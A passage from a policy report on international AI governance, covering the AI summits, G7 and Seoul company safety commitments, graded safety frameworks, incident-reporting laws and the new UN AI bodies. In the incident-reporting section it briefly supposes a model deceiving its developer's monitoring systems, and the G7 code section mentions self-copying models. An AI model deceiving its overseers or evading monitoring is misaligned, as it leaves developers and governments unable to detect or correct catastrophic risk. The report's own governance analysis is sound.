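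Four summits are too few to fully separate the effects of host, agenda and size. Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities, and the host has also chosen the guests. Still, the agenda and American policy each changed at identifiable times, and both changes explain the Paris result better than size does.

The reported American demand to leave out the United Nations is the most direct attempt in the series to use a summit against a universal body. Otherwise, participants have mostly treated the UN as a partner. The UN and two of its agencies sent representatives to Bletchley Park, according to the UK Government's official list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The leaders in Seoul welcomed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and in Paris the UN Environment Programme helped launch a coalition on AI's environmental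 effects.

### Seven governments and six companies at Évian

The G7 met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, four months after the New Delhi summit and with the same American administration in office. If a large number of participants were the main obstacle to firm promises on frontier AI, this smaller group should have made firmer promises than those made in New Delhi.

France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce, and several start-ups. They joined the leaders for what Brookings calls an unprecedented working lunch on regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. France also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout the discussions.

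The leaders adopted nine declarations. One called for a safer internet for children, with age-appropriate chatbots, joint measures against AI-generated abuse material and compatible rules across advanced economies. Their other discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The declarations didn't mention the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, although its reporting framework had been updated when G7 ministers met the month before.

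Seven governments agreed on protecting children but did not take up the severe-risk thresholds that 27 had planned in Seoul. Perhaps they would have done so under a different American president, but the group's small size was not enough to secure agreement.

The lunch also gave companies, including Salesforce, better access to the G7 leaders on AI than most governments had. More than 180 governments had no seat at Évian. Leaders have good reasons to talk to the developers, who know the most about the newest models and would have to carry out any promise about testing them.

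### Invite everyone early, or start small?

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Adan argued in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* that rich countries were underestimating the value of inviting poorer ones. Adan accepted that small groups agree faster and that a few countries were then producing most of the risk. But Adan thought any agreement would eventually need many more members, because a single country could undermine the others' efforts, for example by failing to stop the publication of dangerous biological design tools.

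Adan thought governments that took part early would be more likely to stay committed. They could also object to parts of the first texts that would put off later joiners, such as an emphasis on stopping the spread of technology that poorer countries want for development. Governments that rich countries excluded might turn to a rival coalition, perhaps one led by China.

Adan's historical examples, the investment agreement and ACTA, are weaker evidence than they look, because France and the European Parliament did more to stop those treaties than any excluded country did. Adan also mentions a counterexample, the global minimum tax, which spread from a small group to more than 130 countries. But resentment of the OECD talks has since helped to produce the UN tax negotiations, which makes the tax better evidence for Adan's view than it was.

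The evidence from the summits is mixed. All three African countries that signed at Bletchley Park (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) signed again in Seoul. Kenya then joined the institute network and was a guest at Évian. Brazil was also invited to Bletchley Park but did not sign in Seoul. Hosts also tend to invite governments they expect to cooperate, so Kenya's later participation may be due as much to its existing willingness to cooperate as to Britain's invitation.

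Many countries that were left out at first still signed later. At least 58 of the 86 countries that signed in New Delhi had not signed at Bletchley Park. But the New Delhi declaration required almost nothing of them. A text that restricted the release of model weights, for instance, would be a much better test of whether early exclusion had reduced trust in the organisers.

China's case is harder to judge. A Chinese vice minister attended a senior meeting on the second day at Bletchley Park, but Britain left China off the list of participants. The organisers in Seoul did not invite China to the leaders' session, and it does not belong to the institute network. In 2025 it proposed its own AI organisation. It might not have done so if it had been included more fully, or it might have wanted to lead one anyway.

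Chatham House reached a different conclusion from Adan's while the New Delhi summit was still going on. It thought the summit was too crowded and had too many agendas to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. It recommended working out solutions in smaller expert or regional meetings, with support from countries such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, before taking them to large gatherings. Its prediction about New Delhi was right, but US behaviour in Paris suggests that a less crowded summit would have struggled too. Chatham House itself says that many efforts cannot start without support from Washington and Beijing, and making a meeting smaller doesn't provide that support.

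These two positions are closer than they first appear. Chatham House wants its small meetings to draw on experts from around the world and warns against reproducing existing inequalities of power. The remaining dispute is whether countries that arrive later can change the text. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) object to inclusion that means developing countries attend on the sidelines or sign agreements that others have already drafted. Chatham House's plan could easily turn into that, but it need not, since countries that were absent from the drafting of the Copenhagen Accord shaped its fund and its checks at Cancún a year later.

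Campaigners and researchers also complain that they can now get into the summits but have no influence there. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox". India set up working groups before its summit and put civil society sessions on the main programme. But the organisers kept civil society groups out on the day Prime Minister Modi addressed heads of state and technology executives. Alanoca and Okolo add that the summit's dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Hickok and colleagues also point out that nobody tracks whether governments and companies keep the promises they make from one summit to the next, so a group that won a concession would have trouble holding anyone to it.

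This evidence concerns campaigners and academics, whose influence can differ from their governments'. Developing countries' governments did get an agenda they wanted in New Delhi, because India was the host. The declaration dealt with access to AI resources and locally useful innovation, and 22 countries signed a separate charter on spreading AI more democratically, according to Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026). More than 100 countries had taken part in Paris as well, without the same effect on the agenda, so hosting seems to bring much more influence than attending.

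### A core group and a wider circle

In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting the summits into two tracks in a memo for Oxford University's Martin School. In Track 1, a small group of countries would deal with governing the most advanced AI. They would qualify by criteria such as their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts or regulations. Leading companies would also take part, possibly as observers. In Track 2, a much wider set of countries would discuss how AI could serve the public interest.

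The memo suggests 16 possible members for Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. This list adds five members to the leaders' group from Bletchley Park, most importantly China and India. Unlike the G7 and the institute network, Track 1 would include both the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI.

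No African or Latin American country is on the list. The memo publishes its criteria, which the G7 ministers never did when they chose "systemically significant" countries for the G20. But it sets no thresholds, so Brazil or Kenya couldn't tell how far it is from qualifying. Track 1's members would also have powers beyond its own subject. They would choose each host from among themselves and form the committee that helps decide who joins Track 2. Developing countries have had the most influence through hosting, so the hosting rule could harm them more than exclusion from the technical talks.

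Other proposals deal with the lack of continuity between summits. A small permanent team would work on every summit, and each host would add its own staff. The previous, current and next hosts would plan the agenda together over several years, and ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits. The memo is cautious about giving the permanent team's job to an existing organisation. The OECD has the staff, for example, but China is not a member and might not trust it. The memo also recommends regular contact with the UN, partly to make the summits more legitimate.

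Little of this has happened. In a July 2026 update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues report that the series still depends on informal arrangements, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat. They repeat the call for two tracks, a more durable secretariat and technical meetings. Meanwhile, outside groups are trying to fill some of the gap. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), Partnership on AI offers regular calls in which experts can prepare recommendations for the next host.

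The main change is that governments now announce hosts further ahead, as the memo had recommended. Switzerland will hold the 2027 summit in Geneva. The United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028, although Hickok and colleagues noted in March 2026 that this was not yet confirmed. Both countries volunteered, and there is still no core group to choose between candidates or rule that would give a poorer country a turn.

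## Company safety commitments made at small-group forums

Companies have also made safety commitments at these forums. Usually a host government brings the leading developers together and announces a text they have accepted, and each company then writes its own policy for carrying it out. This process takes months rather than the years a treaty takes, and no parliament has to approve the commitments.

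A safety commitment that a company makes at a small-group forum can fail because its terms are so vague that almost any conduct meets them, because nobody is responsible for checking compliance, or because the only penalty for breaking it is bad publicity. Governments that did not attend the forum also have no right to ask the company what it has done.

At the Bletchley Park summit, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. Britain knew the companies were late because it had hosted the summit and had testers waiting, but most governments would have had no way to find out.

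### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

The framework has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close its models are to them. It also has to describe what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

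Each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk. One company might decide that a model is intolerable if it could help a beginner make a known pathogen, while another might set its threshold at helping an expert design a new one. The second company could then release a model that the first would have to hold back, and both would be keeping their commitments.

The text also leaves a lot to the companies' judgement. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in its eight numbered paragraphs, including in the promise to assess risks before and during training. Companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit justifies. They only have to explain how, "if at all", they involve outsiders in checking whether they follow their own frameworks.

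Under the commitments, companies should still share the more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, defined as those of the countries where they are headquartered. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) examines who should receive what. Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI signed the commitments just before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). This brought the total to 20 companies from six countries.

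| Home country | Signatories | Had published a safety framework by December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 9 of 11 |
| China | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI | 0 of 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | 1 of 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | Cohere | 1 of 1 |
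| France | Mistral AI | 0 of 1 |

None of the other 187 UN members is the home government of a signatory. That includes Britain, which co-hosted the summit, because Google DeepMind's parent company is headquartered in the United States. A company can choose to treat another government as a trusted actor, but no government can require it to.

The last column of the table comes from *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR does not count IBM, which summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, whose framework is for AI that runs on its own devices. Several important developers never signed, including China's DeepSeek and Alibaba. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, isn't on METR's list either.

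### Grading the frameworks

Publishing a framework is the easiest part of keeping the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to assess what they commit companies to do. The criteria draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

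The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, the central commitment in the Seoul text. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development, and several measured their risk relative to competitors. If each company allows itself whatever its rivals do, they can all lower their standards together without breaking their own rules.

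Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying each other. They acknowledge that it may be unfair to hold a young industry to standards that aviation developed over decades.

These scores measure what companies have written down, which could be better or worse than their actual practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more of those practices. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

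| Company | Signed in Seoul or later | Published a framework | Overall grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F (0.47) |
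| Mistral | Yes | No | F (0.33) |

By then, Z.ai and Mistral were about sixteen months late with their frameworks. Anthropic and Meta said in the institute's survey that they had substantially implemented theirs, but no one outside the companies was responsible for confirming this.

The four companies with the highest grades all signed, but this is weak evidence that signing helped. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so the companies already most concerned about safety may have been more willing to sign. Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign, got a higher grade than two companies that signed. Signing is also one of the 37 indicators, so it automatically raises a company's grade slightly.

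The institute campaigns on AI risk, and two other indicators track whether companies answered its survey and whether they endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Four companies' grades fell from the previous edition, in winter 2025, and only Meta's rose. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, could explain part of the fall.

### The promise to stop

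The most demanding commitment in the Seoul text is to halt a model that a company can't make safe. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's change to its safety policy is the best documented. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced binding promises about the company's own conduct with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following on its own. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. Rewriting a policy can improve it, and the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. It is debatable whether a company still meets the Seoul commitment if it no longer promises to stop even if others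 don't, but no court or inspector has the authority to decide.

Companies have a reason to retreat from this promise, because a developer that stops while its rivals continue loses customers and may not make anyone safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. A voluntary text signed by 20 companies doesn't provide that assurance, particularly when some of their strongest competitors haven't signed it.

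### The G7 code and its friends

The G7's older and broader set of commitments is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a list of eleven voluntary actions that G7 leaders agreed on in October 2023. Under the code, developers should test for risks before and after release, including risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. They should also report publicly on what their models can do, share information about incidents, protect model weights from theft, and label AI-generated content where they can. Other actions concern research, technical standards, personal data and copyright.

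Unlike the Seoul text, the code doesn't require companies to set their own thresholds. It rules out systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights" but doesn't define "substantial".

The G7 has no staff to monitor these commitments, so in March 2024 its ministers gave the task to the OECD, much as the nuclear summits relied on the IAEA. That summer the OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by CAIDP, an American policy centre. The reporting framework opened in February 2025, and the OECD published the first 19 reports that April (OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*).

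The first round eventually produced 25 reports. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version meant to attract smaller firms, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it (OECD, 2026). By the end of November, the OECD's public list included 35 reports from 2026, for a total of 60.

This growth is a poor measure of participation by frontier AI developers. The organisations that reported in 2026 include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, but also the Paris public transport operator and a preparatory school in South Korea. Mistral had pledged to report but had not done so. Amazon and SoftBank, which reported in 2025, had pledged to report again but had not done so either. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have never taken part.

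Thirty of the 35 reports came from organisations based in G7 countries. The framework is open to organisations from other countries, and India's Infosys has reported twice, but no African or Latin American organisation has. The reports are public, so governments outside the G7 get the same information as members. The OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports, so neither group knows whether the information is true.

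Governments outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, as Newsday reported. By March 2026 it had 66 members, about a third as many as the UN. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports in *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) that 34 of them attended a meeting in Tokyo that month, with ministers from Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Indonesia and Peru among the participants. Brazil attended as an observer.

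Members support "the spirit" of the process, but the G7 agreed on the code before the group existed, so members from outside the G7 had no part in writing it. The action plan from Tokyo consists of voluntary activities for members, including workshops on the reporting framework, shared training materials, and a study of how the framework fits with national rules, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (*「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*). The World Bank, which co-hosted the meeting, announced an academy to train officials in poorer countries.

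This helps a ministry with few AI specialists. It resembles the Financial Stability Board's regional groups, which were better at spreading rules than at letting non-members write them. The code is supposed to be a "living document", but it still has its original eleven actions. A revision that the Friends Group had asked for would be good evidence of the group's influence.

### New Delhi's different request

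At the 2026 summit in New Delhi, companies instead made two voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced and leading frontier developers endorsed alongside Indian companies (Fortune, 2026). The first is to produce evidence about how people use AI, to inform policy on subjects such as jobs. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said companies would share this as "anonymised and aggregated insights" (LatestLY). The second is to evaluate models in more languages and local contexts, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

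Neither New Delhi commitment involves thresholds or stopping, so the text demands much less of companies on severe risks than the Seoul one does. But a government in a country where few people speak English may learn more from a test in its own language than from a threshold that a company discusses with officials in Washington. Vaishnaw presented the commitments as a "Global South-led perspective" on governing AI, and in this case the host seems to have shaped what companies promised.

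The New Delhi commitments have the same weakness as the earlier ones if a company does nothing. They also don't settle who chooses the data. A company that releases only aggregated figures decides which questions people can answer with them, and a labour ministry in Dhaka can't demand a breakdown for Bangladesh.

### Do promises replace rules or prepare them?

Critics suspect that governments accept company promises to avoid making rules. When Computer Weekly asked the British government in 2024 when it would push for mandatory commitments, it answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* points out that the G7's work on AI has so far produced principles and codes but no enforceable regulation.

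The G7 had presented its code as temporary, for companies to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". In 2025 CAIDP urged the G7 to turn the code into enforceable law. But that year's summit in Canada concentrated on growth and getting more businesses to use AI, which Shamir and Khullar (2025) complained about in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*.

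This shows that the G7 went no further than promises, but not that the promises kept it from going further. Shamir and Khullar blame a wider turn towards competition and innovation, which also affected formal legislation. The EU, for example, withdrew a proposed law on AI liability that year. The best evidence that promises replace rules would be a government that dropped a planned rule and gave the promises as its reason. Britain's answer in 2024 comes closest, but Britain had not announced a binding international rule to drop. The UN was also not close to agreeing on a treaty about frontier models that the Seoul text could have displaced.

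There is better evidence that voluntary promises help lead to laws. Several companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and the Seoul text made this a shared expectation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish them. According to Stelling and colleagues, the law also covers models that companies use only internally, and a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. In the EU, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

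California and New York also require companies to report "critical safety incidents", which the Seoul text never mentioned. These include theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to injury or death, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute sets out the deadlines:

| Rule | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
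| --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

These deadlines add a requirement missing from some companies' own policies. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body about incidents. In its framework, Google DeepMind only "aims" to tell governments about a model that poses a serious unresolved risk to the public.

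The Seoul summit was only partly responsible for the laws that require AI companies to publish a safety framework. Legislators could have copied Anthropic's policy without it, and participants at the July meeting that Brookings co-organised said California's reporting rules draw on the state's own expert report and the International AI Safety Report. The summit probably made the legislators' job easier. Companies in several countries had already promised to publish a framework by the time lawmakers were writing the requirement, so it was hard for those companies to argue that compliance was impossible.

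The law now also requires some of the easier steps that companies had promised, such as publishing documents and reporting incidents, which demand little of a developer compared with abandoning a model. SB 53 lets companies write their own frameworks, so a company that fears a fine has a reason to promise less. A month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its binding promise to pause, and it now has a separate compliance framework for California and the EU. The timing may be a coincidence, since competition also gave it a reason to drop the promise. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as violating a framework. A regulator would have trouble proving that a company broke a promise that it "may consider" pausing.

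### What reaches everyone else

As with testing, countries without such laws still benefit if the laws lead a company to fix a dangerous model. Officials in Accra or Lima can also read the frameworks published under California law and compare the companies' promises.

Incident reports are different. If a developer discovered that a model running in Nairobi had been deceiving the company's monitoring systems in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, the developer would have to tell the Californian authorities within 15 days and, from January 2027, those in New York within 72 hours. None of these rules gives Kenya's government a right to the report.

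Companies also share some information only with one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous abilities in their models. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had done so, but did not say which companies had shared what. A government outside the United States may therefore know less about a weakness in an American model than the developer's competitors do.

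Kenya could pass its own reporting law, but it would need a market that companies don't want to leave and an agency able to enforce the law. At a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without such an agency. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, said that small states can't dictate the rules for AI systems from elsewhere, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Both thought countries needed to work together, Teo through shared testing standards and Gobind through regional institutions in Southeast Asia.

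Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, suggested on the same panel that existing reporting systems could develop into an international centre for responding to AI incidents. Such a centre would help outsiders if every government could receive its warnings, but Kenya would be no better off than it is now if only OECD members could.

At a G7 lunch in Évian, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed something similar (Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026)). The lunch produced no binding commitments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports the proposal if civil society and governments take part and the results are enforceable. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created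 in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore those standards risk being blacklisted in financial markets.

A blacklist should worry countries outside the group more than the voluntary promises do. Unlike the promises, it makes a small group's standards effective far beyond its members, but it does so by restricting access to finance for countries that refuse standards they didn't write. An AI version could restrict access to chips or models instead.

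Under the Seoul text, agreements made in universal bodies could still affect companies' frameworks, because companies' thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If the UN agreed on a threshold for some dangerous ability, and the United States and China accepted it, 14 of the 20 signatories would already have promised to bring their frameworks into line. But if a UN majority adopted the threshold without those two governments, the clause would not apply to those 14 companies.

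## What the United Nations has built for AI

The UN's two new AI bodies are a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting open to every government, first held in Geneva in July 2026. Neither has the power to set a threshold for any dangerous AI ability, and the UN has not agreed on one. The UN Secretary-General had proposed much of this arrangement before the first AI summit, though supporters often present both bodies as an answer to exclusive summits.

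### Plans from before Bletchley Park

In May 2020 United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres published a road map on digital cooperation and announced in it an advisory body on AI. His reasons were that developing countries were largely absent from the main AI forums or poorly represented in them, that nobody was coordinating the more than 160 existing sets of AI principles, and that governments lacked expertise.

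Exclusion from small-group forums was therefore a stated reason from the start. But Guterres was writing three years before the Bletchley Park summit, and his examples of existing initiatives included the OECD's AI observatory and the Global Partnership on AI. UNESCO, a universal body, also acted on AI before any AI summit did. Its members adopted their recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.

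The advisory body took more than three years to appear. Guterres proposed it again in the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), an April policy brief, along with an annual forum that would review progress on digital policy but "not seek to negotiate outcomes". That was a month before the G7 launched its Hiroshima process and more than six months before the Bletchley summit. The brief's case for acting on AI rested mainly on companies releasing products before anyone had properly assessed the consequences, and had little to do with which governments attended which meetings.

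In July 2023 Guterres told the Security Council that generative AI had shocked and impressed him, and that governing it required a universal approach (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023)). He had earlier asked member states to set up the advisory body, but now said he would convene it himself. Britain had called this debate, the Council's first on AI, and announced its own summit a month before. The coming summit may have hurried Guterres, but he cited the technology as his reason.

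UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched his advisory body on AI on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened. Its 39 members served in a personal capacity, according to the SDG Knowledge Hub's *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance*, whereas the 2020 plan had included governments. In his launch remarks, *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, Guterres complained that "a handful of companies and countries" held most of the expertise. Lack of expertise is a different problem from exclusion, since a country can attend every summit and still lack experts.

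### Two resolutions and a compact

On 21 March 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, 78/265, which promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for development. The United States led the resolution, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. On 1 July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, 78/311, on helping developing countries build the capacity to use AI. The United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. Both were non-binding, and neither created a new body.

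Exclusion can't explain the American resolution, because the United States belonged to all seven of the initiatives that the Advisory Body later counted. It brought the UN ideas it had already worked out with allies, which is how defenders of small groups think the process should work. China's motives are less clear. Britain had left China out of the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, and China may have wanted to lead the countries that had been left out entirely. But it had other reasons to offer developing countries training and technology.

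In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital policy that Guterres had proposed in 2021. In it they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue. Only days earlier, the Advisory Body had published its finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven initiatives, too late to have influenced the Compact much.

### Why states created the panel and the Dialogue

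Resolution 79/325 set out how the two bodies would work. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025 after months of negotiations (Mishra and Manger, 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*). Costa Rica and Spain chaired the talks.

The stated aims of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) are to promote scientific understanding, support the UN's development goals and close digital divides. The text doesn't mention the G7, the AI summits or any excluded country.

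Oweke, who took part on behalf of the developing countries, gives the best account of what negotiators wanted. He compares the Dialogue with the UN tax convention and a new platform for countries in debt, both attempts to correct rules that OECD members or creditors had shaped. Many governments had found those rules painful to change later and saw the UN as a way to avoid the same trouble with AI. If he is right, exclusion helped create the Dialogue, but much of the relevant experience came from tax and debt.

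The Dialogue's co-chairs gave other explanations a year after states created it, at a press event in Geneva recorded in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Egriselda López of El Salvador traced the Dialogue to years of deliberation that began with the Compact. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia said Guterres had told them that more than 100 countries had recently had no involvement in AI affairs, and that this had motivated them to bring in as many as possible. His account explains how the co-chairs ran the meeting better than it explains why states created the Dialogue.

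The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of co-chairs from two smaller states as a move away from the usual Western countries. But the resolution required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and Estonia, one of the two states chosen, belongs to the EU and the OECD.

| Step | Date | Proposed before the Bletchley summit? | Role of exclusion from small groups |
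| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory body | October 2023 | Yes, in 2020 | One of three reasons given in 2020 |
| US-led resolution | March 2024 | Not publicly | None, since its sponsor was an insider |
| China-led resolution | July 2024 | Not publicly | Possible, but without direct evidence |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | Yes, in 2021 | Probably minor |
| Panel and Dialogue | August 2025 | Yes, in outline, in 2023 | A real motive, drawn partly from tax and debt |

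The AI summits therefore didn't give the UN the idea of working on AI. They could still have affected how urgently governments pursued that work, but no account of the negotiations establishes whether they did.

### What Washington objects to

The United States let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote. Four weeks later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that his government "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The General Assembly held a launch event for the Dialogue the next day.

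In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote, which is common at the UN and is weak evidence of their views. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The first of Washington's three main objections concerns sovereignty. In a 2025 statement to the Assembly's committee on disarmament and security, the United States called attempts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said that governance must respect national sovereignty. This objection applies poorly to the bodies the Assembly created, because the panel's reports have to be "non-prescriptive" and the Dialogue can only hold discussions. But Washington has some reason to worry about what they might lead to. Guterres welcomed calls in 2023 for a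 UN entity modelled on bodies such as the IAEA, and in Geneva he called for a global system to govern AI. Oweke adds that the Compact's review could open talks on a treaty.

Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the White House also does not want to give international organisations authority over standards that Russia and China could influence. The United States has less control in the General Assembly than in the G7, because it has one vote there and no veto, but staying away doesn't fix this. Its vote against the panel's members did not change the outcome, and a smaller American role leaves more room for China.

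Kratsios argued in New Delhi that bureaucracy would hold back the adoption of AI (AFP, 2026). Tammsaar conceded in Geneva that AI was developing faster than anyone could react. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, responded to the general worry about speed by saying that governments needn't wait for all 193 members to agree. She cited India, where she said pressure had quickly led to the removal of a Grok chatbot feature that undressed women in photographs. But Togo has a far smaller market and couldn't expect the same response.

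The American position has changed more than the UN has. The United States led the 2024 resolution, but eighteen months later, under a new president, it was rejecting UN governance of AI. Small groups give Washington an alternative to the UN, and its AI policy favours working with like-minded nations. But it also refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, so the existence of summits does not explain its opposition to the UN well. In June 2026 a State Department official still saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", which leaves some room for practical work.

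### Who came to Geneva

The Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026 was open to all 193 UN members. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Even the lower country count, 163, is 84% of the UN's members. The summits in Paris and New Delhi each drew a little over 100 countries.

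Attendance is weak evidence of legitimacy, because most governments already have diplomats in Geneva and can send them to a meeting cheaply. The number of ministers who attended is better evidence, since they had to travel and put other work aside.

The organisers also received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations. In more than 500 of them, about a third, respondents asked for the process to continue, according to the UN's launch statement, carried by IT-Online. However, people who write to a UN consultation are likely to favour such consultations.

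The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty, Brookings reports. It had sent its vice president to the Paris summit and Kratsios to the one in New Delhi, so it gave the UN meeting less weight than either. But a speaker's rank is only a rough guide to a government's interest, since the EU's statement also came from an official, the head of the European Commission's digital department.

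### What two days produced

López had said before the meeting that it should produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. But governments negotiated no text in Geneva. The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of "emerging convergence":

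- AI has great promise for development if countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills shape who can develop and govern AI.
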